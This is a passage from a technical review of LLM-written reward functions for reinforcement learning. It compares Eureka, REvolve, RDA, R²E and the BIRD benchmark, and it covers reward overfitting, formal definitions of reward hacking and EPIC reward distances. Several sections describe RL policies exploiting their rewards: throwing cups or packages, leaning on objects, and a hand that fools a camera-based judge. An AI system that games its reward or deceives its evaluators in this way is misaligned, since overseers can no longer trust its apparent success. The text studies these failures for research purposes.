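If better tuning explains the gains, a search that can't add terms should also beat hand-written rewards. In the second AutoRL study, *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Faust, Francis and Mehta ran such a search on four simulated bodies in MuJoCo. Three had to travel as far as possible and the fourth had to stand up. The search could change only the weights in each task's standard reward. It trained up to 1,000 agents per task, 100 at a time, and used a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next set of weights.

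The reweighted rewards outperformed the hand-tuned ones with the same learner settings. This gain might have come from the 1,000 training runs spent on tuning rather than from changing the reward, so Faust and colleagues also kept the standard reward and used the same optimiser to tune the learner's own settings, such as its learning rate. Tuning the reward did better on all four tasks with a learning algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC), and on two with PPO. The differences were fairly small on simple tasks and large on the most complex one, a running humanoid, where tuning the reward beat tuning the learner by 489% with SAC and 64% with PPO.

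Large gains on hard tasks are weak evidence that machine-designed rewards contain new ideas. Ma and colleagues argue that hard tasks leave more room for unfamiliar rewards, but AutoRL's gains also grew with complexity, and it could use only the terms that people had chosen. The weights on those terms may simply be harder to set by hand when a body has many joints.

### One human reward against hundreds

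Eureka's main result compares one human-written reward with the best of up to 400 machine-written ones. Training new policies with the winning reward removes most of the luck in its original training run, but that reward was still chosen from hundreds of candidates.

Whether this is unfair depends on the question. Someone who needs a robot to pour from a kettle cares only about which reward works better, and the number of failed attempts matters only for the time and computing they use. That number matters a great deal to the claim that machines design rewards in a better way than people do. A fair test of that claim would give a person the same number of training runs and the same summaries after each one, and Ma and colleagues didn't run that test. The people who wrote the human rewards were active researchers who had designed the tasks themselves, but with more attempts they could probably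 have improved on a reward that succeeds 11% of the time.

The search also has an advantage because it selects reward functions by the same measure that decides the final comparison. The human-written reward for CatchUnderarm, by contrast, gives credit for the right orientation as well as the right position, but the fitness measure gives no credit for orientation.

The PPO settings, however, favoured the human rewards. Ma and colleagues noticed that learning curves were less smooth on average under Eureka's rewards, and they suspect these settings are the reason. Eureka's lead might have been larger if the settings had been tuned for each reward.

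Later researchers have had mixed success in reproducing that lead. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R²E*, reran Eureka with a different language model, Qwen3-Max, on six Isaac Gym tasks. Eureka beat the human reward on four of them, including the drawer task, where fitness was 0.38 against 0.12. It did slightly worse on a four-legged walker and much worse on turning an object with the Shadow Hand, at 4.9 against 6.9. In the original study, Eureka matched or beat the human reward on every Isaac Gym task.

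### The typical reward and the selected one

Most machine-written rewards are worse than the published results suggest, because those results cover only the best ones. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) measured the gap in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. They compared Eureka with their own system, LEARN-Opt, which doesn't need a fitness function from the user. It has a language model read a description of the task, write three programs for judging policies, and pick each round's winner by majority vote.

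The researchers ran each system ten times on each of five tasks. Each run trained about 40 candidates and returned one winner. They then trained four policies under each winner with new random seeds. The table gives the average over the ten winners and the result for the best one. The first two tasks are scored by error, so lower is better.

| Task | Human reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best |
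|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (error × 1,000) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Hovering (distance from target) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant (speed) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Opening a drawer (share of steps with it open) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average winner did worse than the human reward on all five tasks, for both systems. The best of the ten winners did better on four of the five, but some of those margins are well within the noise, and Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best winner using the same four policies whose scores they report. A user who runs either system once should therefore expect a reward somewhat worse than the expert's, even though the run picks its winner from 40 candidates.

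These results come from a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, and a stronger one might do better on average. Giving LEARN-Opt a fitness function also helped, raising its average winner for the ant to 7.01, almost level with the human reward. Luck also raised some winners' scores. In the drawer task, LEARN-Opt's ten winners averaged 0.36 on the random seed used during the search but only 0.15 on new seeds.

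Other systems also depend on selecting among candidate rewards. *RF-Agent* (2026), which organises its attempts as a search tree, notes that early rewards for complex tasks often score close to zero. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), three of ten runs produced a driver that beat GT Sophy, an established racing agent with a hand-designed reward. A baseline adapted from Text2Reward, which doesn't search over several rewards per round, beat GT Sophy in one of ten runs.

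A reward function can score poorly and still be aimed at the right goal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a check, tried during the development of a new method, of whether each reward written by Claude Opus 5 gave more to an expert policy than to one that acted at random. The check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates on four robot-arm tasks, so the researchers dropped it. Nearly all the model's rewards therefore seem to favor roughly the right behavior but differ in how well a policy can be trained on them, which tuning would be expected to improve.

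The model's quality also seems to matter less than we might expect if the model's ideas were the main source of the gains. When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, Eureka's scores fell, but it still matched or beat the human reward on most Isaac Gym tasks.

### What the later rounds change

Published systems use different models, tasks and amounts of training, so it is hard to tell why one does better than another. *Bird's-Eye View* introduces a benchmark called BIRD that holds these fixed. The paper compares six of BIRD's 14 methods on 21 tasks: ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, one task for each of five MuJoCo bodies, four in which a robot assists a person, and two in which a humanoid must walk or crawl. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search ran for five iterations of eight candidates, except for CARD, which trains only four policies.

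REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the humanoid. None of the other methods was consistently ahead of the rest. CARD did worst, but by less than the researchers had expected given that it used about a tenth of the training. This is some evidence against the idea that effort explains everything, since it suggests that much of the benefit comes within the first few attempts.

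All the methods gained less from later iterations than from early ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests this is probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later iterations mainly adjust the coefficients, though the researchers didn't count the edits of each kind. They also found that the rewards moved little, if at all, towards the benchmarks' own rewards over the five iterations.

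They then tested 30 design choices by adding each one to Eureka, RDA or CARD on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest under its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its own work

The first and third of these concern how the loop picks winners, and the other two concern how it reports results. Several choices meant to produce better ideas had no clear benefit, including advice on reward engineering, breaking the task into subtasks, and having the model describe its design before writing the code. Feedback on each term of the reward had no clear benefit either. That seems to conflict with the drop in Eureka's scores when Ma and colleagues removed such feedback, but they used a much weaker model and different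 tasks. Claude Opus 5 may need less help to see which term is at fault. *Bird's-Eye View* didn't vary the model, so its data can't show whether that explains the difference.

Chang and colleagues' system, R²E, allows a more direct comparison of new terms with adjusted ones because it assigns the two jobs to separate prompts. An "Explorer" proposes new terms and unusual structures. A "Guardian" only smooths and rescales the best reward so far. An "Evolver" combines parts of two good rewards. On a task in which a robot hand turns an object, the Explorer's rewards averaged 4.9, the Evolver's 17.7 and the Guardian's 18.8. The human reward scored 11.4.

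Timing exaggerates this gap, because R²E uses the Explorer mostly in early rounds and the Guardian mostly in late ones, when the best reward so far is already good. Removing any one of the three roles lowered the final score on both tasks that Chang and colleagues tested. Adding a new term usually seems to make a reward worse, but the search still benefits from the few terms that don't.

### The case for more than tuning

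People who credit the search with discovery can point to a test in Eureka, where two rounds of 16 candidates beat a single round of 32. If only the number of attempts mattered, the two should have done equally well, so the feedback from the first round must have improved the second.

The BIRD researchers repeated this kind of test with Claude Opus 5 on the ten Meta-World tasks. With 16 candidates, writing them all at once or over several rounds made no difference on seven tasks. On three harder tasks, including opening a drawer, a single round did worst. With 80 candidates, a single round did about as well as ten rounds of eight. Feedback seems to matter most when a task is hard and attempts are few, and a strong model can make up for a lack of feedback with a large enough batch of first attempts.

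Chang and colleagues' figures for the ant favour feedback more strongly. The human reward scores 6.33 on this task.

| Rounds | Candidates per round | Total candidates | Ant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 4.83 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 6.08 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 5.76 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 6.57 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 7.26 |
| 5 | 24 | 120 | 7.98 |

Five rounds of 8 candidates did better than three rounds of 16, despite using fewer candidates in total. The score keeps rising with the number of candidates, and the machine-designed reward overtakes the human one only after about 40. Researchers who stopped at 20 would have concluded that people write better rewards for this task.

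How the search chooses its attempts can matter too. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) let a language-model agent consult the full history of results and decide what to try next, whereas earlier systems follow a fixed script. With the same number of evaluations, the agent's success rate on manipulation tasks was 29.9% above the average of the methods they compared it with.

None of these results shows that the extra rounds produced new ideas, because feedback can guide the choice of weights as well as terms. In the Kettle example, one round of feedback led to a large gain with almost no change to the reward's structure.

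Better evidence for invention comes from tasks where the first attempts fail completely. In LiftUnderarm, two robot hands have to lift a pot by its handles, and every reward in R²E's first round scored zero. A search that only adjusts weights then has little guidance, because the scores don't show which failure is closest to working. According to Chang and colleagues, the Explorer analyzed the failed rewards and wrote one with a different structure that worked, and the Guardian's adjustments then greatly improved performance. A human reward that works even occasionally can provide the same starting point, which may be why Eureka did better when it began with one.

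## The view that a reward fits whatever selected it, whoever wrote it

Both views so far explain a reward by who wrote it. The third view puts more weight on the selection environment: the tasks, simulator, learner and fitness measure used to test and select the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argued something close to this about human designers. People who write a reward make sure it works in the training scenarios they have in mind. The reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in those scenarios, but much weaker evidence of what they want elsewhere, such as on a new type of terrain. The same should be true of a machine designer, whose outer loop tests every reward on a fixed task.

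### Which exploits survive selection

An exploit is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a tray, and its fitness is the share of attempts that end with the cup there. In the simulator, cups can't break and the tray can't move. The table gives four rewards and their scores, all made up.

| Reward | What it pays for | What the arm does during selection | Fitness | Exploit |
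|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gripper near the cup | Hovers beside the cup | 0.04 | Hovering |
| B | Cup near the tray, minus a penalty for moving the tray | Sets the cup down on the tray | 0.88 | None |
| C | Cup near the tray, plus a bonus for speed | Throws the cup onto the tray | 0.93 | Throwing |
| D | Cup near the tray | Sets the cup down on the tray | 0.90 | Dragging the tray to the cup |

Hovering earns plenty of reward under A but ruins fitness, so the loop discards A without anyone having to notice the exploit. Throwing raises fitness, perhaps because more attempts finish in time, so the loop picks C. The tray can't be dragged during selection, so B and D produce the same behaviour, and D's lead of 0.02 is luck. B's penalty would matter on a real table with a loose tray, but it never applies in the simulator, so it gives B no advantage in selection. The same goes for anything else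 missing during selection, such as a fragile cup or an action that resets the task without penalty.

A person who looked only at fitness would choose C too. Most people would also watch the arm, see it throwing cups and reject C. Somebody probably watched the drawer-opening arm in the same way before adding its penalty for bad style. But a person who watches the arm is using a stricter selector than the loop, and an engineer can give the loop a stricter one too. Watching wouldn't help with D, because nothing looks wrong during selection.

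A search through hundreds of rewards is also more likely than a search through four to find one like C, so machine-designed rewards could contain more exploits in practice even if authorship made no difference.

### People overfit rewards too

Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward's success depends on the learner. They use the term "learning context" for a learning algorithm together with its settings and the environment. Write M(r, D) for the average fitness of policies trained under reward r in a set of contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfit to a few contexts D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

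M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where D is a wider range of contexts. In other words, r₁ wins where the designer tested it and loses in general.

Their first study used the hungry-thirsty world, with episodes of 200 steps. They trained ten Q-learning agents under each of 5,196 reward functions and scored each function by how many steps its agents spent free of hunger over 2,000 episodes. Then they changed one setting of the learner and ranked the rewards again. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by human experts. The table shows how well the rankings agree, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for opposite rankings.

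| Change to the learner | Rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor from 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Changing a single setting almost completely changed how the rewards ranked. Some of this must be noise, because ten agents per reward aren't enough to rank thousands of similar rewards reliably. But large differences remained when Booth and colleagues repeated the extreme cases. One reward gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, its agents averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 steps free of hunger with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000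 and 102,000 with 0.8. One expert's reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. That gap narrowed in 30 further runs but was still statistically significant.

For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the fitness measure itself, with no shaping. Singh and colleagues had found that this reward did very poorly in this world, but their agents used Q-learning and lived much longer.

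For the second study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the hungry-thirsty world, and the ten best earned a bonus. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Every available algorithm could learn from the fitness measure alone, but 97% of participants added shaping.

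Booth and colleagues then trained standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward each participant had tried. They counted a participant as overfitting if a rejected reward produced at least 20,000 more hunger-free steps than the submitted one with any of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit. One had rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

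This test is fairly easy to fail, because the threshold is only 2% of the million steps in a training run and one better result with one algorithm is enough. Choosing a reward that suits the algorithm you plan to use also isn't a mistake, but it causes problems when other people reuse the reward with a different algorithm, as they do with benchmark tasks.

The participants' rewards also had faults like the one in reward D. The best policy solved the task for 83% of the submitted rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to go and eat if the food is close, but to stay at the water and drink forever if the food is far away, because the agent would probably get thirsty on the walk and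 lose reward. Food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained an agent, so someone who trained only a few agents could easily miss the problem.

In the first study, some rewards came from a grid of numbers and others from people, and the rankings were unstable in both cases. This supports the view that it matters little who wrote a reward. The evidence comes from one tiny world, though, and neither study included a machine designer, so it shows that people overfit rewards but not whether they overfit as much as machines do.

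### How closely two measures must agree

Throwing the cup survives selection because the fitness measure approves of it and the designer doesn't. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how closely two reward functions must agree to rule out such conflicts. They call R₁ and R₂ hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

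where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under each reward. One reward stands for what the designer really wants, and the other is the proxy that training tries to raise. If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable, and a change that improves a policy by one measure can never make it worse by the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner values more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner values those two more.

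The robot in this example has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues' main result is about the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random. Over that set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same total. The reason is that a policy's total is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × (discounted number of times π is expected to take action a in state s)

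We can think of each policy as a point whose coordinates are these counts. Each reward then rises fastest in one fixed direction. If these directions differ even slightly for two rewards, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't prevent this, since small steps in every direction are still available there.

Potential-based shaping passes this test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Nearly every other shaped reward fails, whether a person or a machine wrote it, including the drawer reward, which has a term that rewards staying near the handle. A fitness measure that only approximates what the designer wants also fails.

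Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a conflict between any two policies, even ones training would never find, so a hackable reward may cause no trouble in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Imperfect shaping is therefore harmless by this standard as long as training with it still improves on the reference policy's true reward.

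### Using people as the selector

If the selector determines which exploits survive, the obvious remedy is to change it. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fitness formula with people's judgments. The researchers argue that anyone who could write a good fitness measure could as easily write a good reward. That isn't true of the drawer task, where checking whether the drawer is open takes one line but the reward takes six terms. Their argument is more convincing for driving, where people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it.

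In each of seven rounds, GPT-4 writes 16 rewards. Evaluators watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips of the trained policies and pick the one they prefer. They also tick boxes for what was good or needs work, and GPT-4 receives this feedback. An Elo system, like the one used to rate chess players, turns the preferences into fitness scores. Every policy starts at 1,500, and a policy that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons.

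Hazra and colleagues ran both REvolve and Eureka with human evaluators and again with hand-written fitness formulas. New evaluators then compared the best policies.

| Search and selector | Driving | Running humanoid | Hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, people | 1,575 | 1,586 | 1,594 |
| REvolve, formula | 1,529 | 1,514 | 1,524 |
| Eureka, people | 1,499 | 1,557 | 1,522 |
| Eureka, formula | 1,411 | 1,434 | 1,443 |
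| Expert reward | 1,397 | 1,407 | 1,415 |

A human driver scored 1,586 on the driving task, just above REvolve. Having people instead of a formula select the rewards raised Eureka's ratings by 79 to 123 points and REvolve's by 46 to 72. So the choice of selector mattered about as much as the choice of search method.

The rewards that people selected also scored higher on the hand-written formulas, which doesn't fit the third view so well. If a reward fitted its selector, the rewards selected by a formula should have scored higher on that formula. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the human comments were more detailed than the automatic feedback, which for the humanoid was little more than its speed. People may therefore have helped mainly by telling GPT-4 what to fix. The experiments used only two random seeds, so small differences may be due to chance.

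### Using a model that watches

Because human evaluators are slow, *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. The system, RDA, has GPT-5 split an instruction into steps and write rewards with a term for each step. After training, GPT-5 looks at images from three attempts by each policy and scores every step as 0, 0.5 or 1. Each round, RDA selects the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 revises it to correct whatever went wrong.

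In one task, a humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. Under Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package, which counts as a success. Under an early RDA reward, it leaned on the package with its torso. Because its hands were barely touching the package, GPT-5 multiplied the reward for forward movement by the contact score of whichever hand had less contact. The humanoid then got little of that reward unless it pushed with both hands.

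Lee and colleagues compared RDA with the benchmarks' expert rewards and with a version of Eureka that also used GPT-5 and had the same training budget. They measured success with each benchmark's own check, and alignment by having GPT-4.1 rate videos for how well the robot followed the instruction. The table gives alignment first and success second, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | RDA | Eureka | Expert reward |
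|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tabletop tasks | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.68 / 0.74 |
| Humanoid pushes an object | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.42 / 0.20 |
| Humanoid delivers a package | 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.29 / 0.95 | 0.04 / 0.00 |
| Humanoid opens a door and exits | 0.17 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.17 / 0.00 |
| Humanoid plays basketball | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

On the pushing and basketball tasks, RDA followed the instruction better but succeeded less often. Averaged over the four humanoid tasks, RDA scored higher on alignment (0.70 to 0.47) and Eureka scored higher on success (0.52 to 0.42). The third view predicts this, because each system does better on the kind of measure it selects by. The tabletop results fit that view less well, because RDA was slightly ahead on both measures overall. It was the only system to plug in a charger, but it did worse than Eureka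 on both measures at stacking cubes and inserting a peg.

A separate test shows more directly that the visual judge made a difference. Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time on the charger and package tasks. Adding visual analysis raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. As with REvolve, this addition changed the feedback as well as the selector.

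The third view is also a reason to be careful about the expert rewards' poor scores. Lee and colleagues trained all the policies with their own learner and settings. RDA and Eureka had selected their rewards with that learner, but the experts had not. Some of the experts' rewards might do much better with the learner their authors used.

### Judges can make mistakes too

The basketball result looks like a failure of the judge, GPT-4.1. It gave RDA full marks, which its instructions reserved for a robot that had achieved every goal, but the robot never scored a basket. Lee and colleagues report that rewards for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it. A search that selected by those ratings would have stopped there.

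Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, found a similar problem with a four-legged robot that had to trot. Three video models gave one policy an average of 3.94 out of 5, but its gait accuracy, which the researchers calculated from the simulator's data, was 0.0%. Gait accuracy is the product of four scores, for survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so a zero on any one of them makes the result zero. The policy had still failed completely on at least one of the four, and the video models didn't penalise that much. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings can't establish correct coordination on their own.

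But numerical measures aren't always the better guide. When the task was to make a simulated ant crawl sideways like a crab, people tended to prefer the policies from Sadikoglu and colleagues' own system, even though another system's policy had higher contact accuracy. Their system also uses a video model for feedback.

People can be wrong as well. Skalse and colleagues cite a well-known case in which a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a way to check rewards against a person's preferences, but warns that the check can mislead designers if those preferences don't reflect what the person believes. REvolve's evaluators see less than a minute of driving at a time, so they could easily favour a car that drives smoothly but crashes once an hour.

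A judge, whether human or machine, can't object to a fault that never appears during selection, so designers have to change the environment to catch one like the fault in reward D. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes new environments in which to test a reward. In experiments with a simulated designer, it worked better than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two human-driven cars, which a designer looking for hard cases would probably have skipped, but where the reward caused the self-driving car to crash.

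## How closely machine and human rewards agree in numbers

A machine-designed reward and the reference reward should often score the same movement differently if search finds rewards that people wouldn't write, but their scores should rise and fall together if search mostly retunes human rewards. Two measurements of this seem to conflict. Ma and colleagues found mostly weak agreement between Eureka's rewards and the human ones, while *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports fairly close agreement for Eureka and three other methods.

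### From code to correlation

Comparing the code line by line doesn't work, because programs that look different can compute nearly the same thing. For example, the exponentials that GPT-4 added to the Kettle reward behaved almost like the linear terms they replaced. A tiny edit can also have a large effect, since one minus sign turns a reward for approaching the handle into a reward for backing away from it.

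Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why subtracting one reward's numbers from the other's doesn't measure how closely they agree either. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its numbers a lot but leaves the best policy unchanged. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards whose numbers are almost identical, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

Ma and colleagues used Pearson correlation instead. They scored individual transitions, each consisting of a state, the action the agent took there and the state that followed. If x is a transition's score under one reward and y is its score under the other, the correlation is

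ρ = E[ (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) ] / (σₓσᵧ)

where σₓ and σᵧ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. A ρ of 1 means that one score is always a fixed positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A ρ of 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Rescaling either reward by a positive number has no effect.

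### Eureka's correlations

Ma and colleagues studied all nine Isaac Gym tasks because many of them are common in reinforcement learning research, so GPT-4 could have been reproducing familiar rewards with cosmetic changes. They gathered every transition from a training run under one of Eureka's rewards and scored each transition with both that reward and the human one. They then plotted the correlation between the two scores against the trained policy's performance.

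Most of the correlations were weak, which is evidence against the machine-designed rewards being simple copies of the human ones, and most of these weakly correlated rewards outperformed the human ones. The average correlation fell as tasks became harder. The paper also includes two rewards with negative correlations: −0.26 for turning an object with the Shadow Hand and −0.30 for opening the drawer. They scored 1.45 and 11.98 respectively, on a scale where the expert's reward scores 1.

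The downward trend fits Ma and colleagues' idea that human rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, but it has other possible explanations. The Shadow Hand task has 211 observed numbers and the pole-balancing task has 4, so there are many more ways to write a sensible reward for the hand, and two people's rewards for it would probably differ more too. Ma and colleagues note that the tasks with low correlations are less common in the research literature. GPT-4's training data would therefore have included fewer rewards for them to imitate.

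### What raw correlation misses

Shaping can change the correlation between two rewards without changing the best policy. Suppose a gripper is always either far from a handle or near it. A plain reward gives 1 for every step that ends near the handle. A second reward adds potential-based shaping, with a discount factor of 0.5 and a potential of 0 when far and −4 when near. This shaping penalizes the gripper for reaching the handle, but under the 1999 theorem the best policy stays the same for any potential.

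| Step | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Either reward with shaping removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays far | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Far to near | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Near to far | 0 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Stays near | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

Under both rewards, the best policy is to approach the handle and stay there. Under the shaped reward, the gripper immediately gets 4 for leaving, but it then incurs a penalty for coming back. If the four kinds of step are equally common, the raw correlation between the two rewards is −0.24, about as low as in Eureka's printed examples. A negative correlation therefore doesn't show that two rewards have different goals.

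A few very large values can also dominate a correlation. The drawer reward that correlated at −0.30 includes the exponential of 20 times the drawer's opening, which is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,440 at 0.39 metres. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 transitions, the human and machine rewards are identical on 9,960 and range evenly from 0 to 1. On the other 40, the arm has pulled the drawer open with a finger too far past the handle, so the human reward is −1 while the machine reward is 2,440. Those 40 transitions would be enough to bring the correlation over all 10,000 down to about −0.31.

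These numbers are made up, and something quite different may have happened in the real drawer task. A single correlation can't show whether the rewards disagree sharply in a few cases or more generally.

### Taking the shaping out first

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, dealt with shaping by removing it before computing the correlation. They call their measure EPIC, for equivalent-policy invariant comparison. Its first step, canonicalisation, replaces each reward R with

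C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. The formula takes the reward for going from s to s′, adds the discounted average reward for steps out of s′, and subtracts the average reward for steps out of s. The last term is the same for every transition and only centres the result.

Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers the reward for every step out of s by 1. It also lowers the average reward for those steps by 1, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way. The formula gives the same numbers for both of the gripper's rewards, as the table's last column shows.

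The second step turns the correlation between the canonicalised rewards into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. For the gripper it is 0.

Gleave and colleagues tried EPIC on small grids where an agent moves between squares. A sparse reward and a dense one looked quite different but had a distance of 0. Two others had a distance of 0.27, although they led to the same best policy when every move went where the agent intended. If the agent sometimes slipped, one of them made it worth taking a detour around a dangerous square and the other didn't. Whether a distance of around 0.27 matters can therefore depend on the environment.

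They also proved a limit on regret, which is how much reward, as measured by R, an agent loses by following the best policy for the other reward function:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the reward, and K is a number large enough that neither best policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it appears in the sample. The limit falls to zero as D does, but it is loose. The condition on K already keeps each policy's total reward between −K‖R‖ / (1 − γ) and K‖R‖ / (1 − γ), so the regret can't exceed twice that upper value, whatever D is. The theorem therefore adds information only when D is below 0.125.

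### BIRD's distances

The BIRD researchers computed EPIC distances between the benchmarks' reference rewards and the best reward from each iteration of Eureka, RDA, CARD and the Gran Turismo method. They used all ten Meta-World tasks and the four MuJoCo tasks with published reference rewards: half-cheetah, hopper, reacher and swimmer. Each method ran ten times per task.

Each comparison used 1,024 transitions sampled from a policy that was already competent at the task. On Meta-World these policies were scripts, and on MuJoCo they were PPO policies trained on the reference reward. Random reward functions provided a baseline. The table converts each distance D back to a correlation using ρ = 1 − 2D².

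| Rewards compared with the reference reward | EPIC distance | Correlation after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: Eureka, RDA and CARD | about 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Meta-World: Gran Turismo method | about 0.3 | 0.82 |
| Meta-World: random rewards | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| MuJoCo: all four methods | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.82 to 0.60 |
| MuJoCo: random rewards | 0.74 | −0.10 |

These conversions are approximate because the distances are averages. Since the formula squares the distance, converting an average distance can overstate the average correlation but never understate it. For example, distances of 0 and 0.4 convert to correlations of 1 and 0.68, which average 0.84, but their average distance of 0.2 converts to 0.92.

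Even allowing for that, the Meta-World rewards are much closer to the reference rewards than to random ones, which supports the view that machines mostly reward the same things people do. But all the averages are above 0.125, so the theorem does not guarantee that policies trained on these rewards would score well on the reference reward.

Machine-designed rewards mostly didn't move closer to human-written ones during the search for higher fitness, though they should have if people had already found nearly the best rewards. On Meta-World, every method's average distance rose slightly over the five iterations, by at most 0.06. Across the 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. Chance alone would produce about one significant fall, but fewer than ten significant rises. On MuJoCo, the distance rose by 0.06 for Eureka and 0.08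 for RDA and stayed flat for the Gran Turismo method. It fell by 0.10 for CARD, mainly because CARD's first rewards for reacher and swimmer were hardly closer to the reference than random ones.

Closeness to the reference reward didn't predict performance either. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo. On individual tasks it reached 0.4 in either direction, so pooling may hide real relationships that are positive on some tasks and negative on others. Rewards at similar distances from the reference can evidently train very different policies. This fits the view that a reward suits whatever selected it, since these searches selected rewards by how well they worked with a particular learner, not by how closely they matched the benchmark designers' numbers.

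Gleave and colleagues found that distance did predict performance in a maze task. Rewards at distances of about 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward, while rewards at 0.57 and 0.78 produced very poor ones. But they compared near-copies of the true reward with failed attempts to learn it. Most of BIRD's rewards lie between those extremes, where other factors, such as how easily PPO can learn from a reward, may matter more.

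### What a small distance can hide

EPIC can only detect disagreements that affect the transitions in its sample. To show this, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward for the maze called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent trained on Mirage did about as badly as agents trained on the failed rewards.

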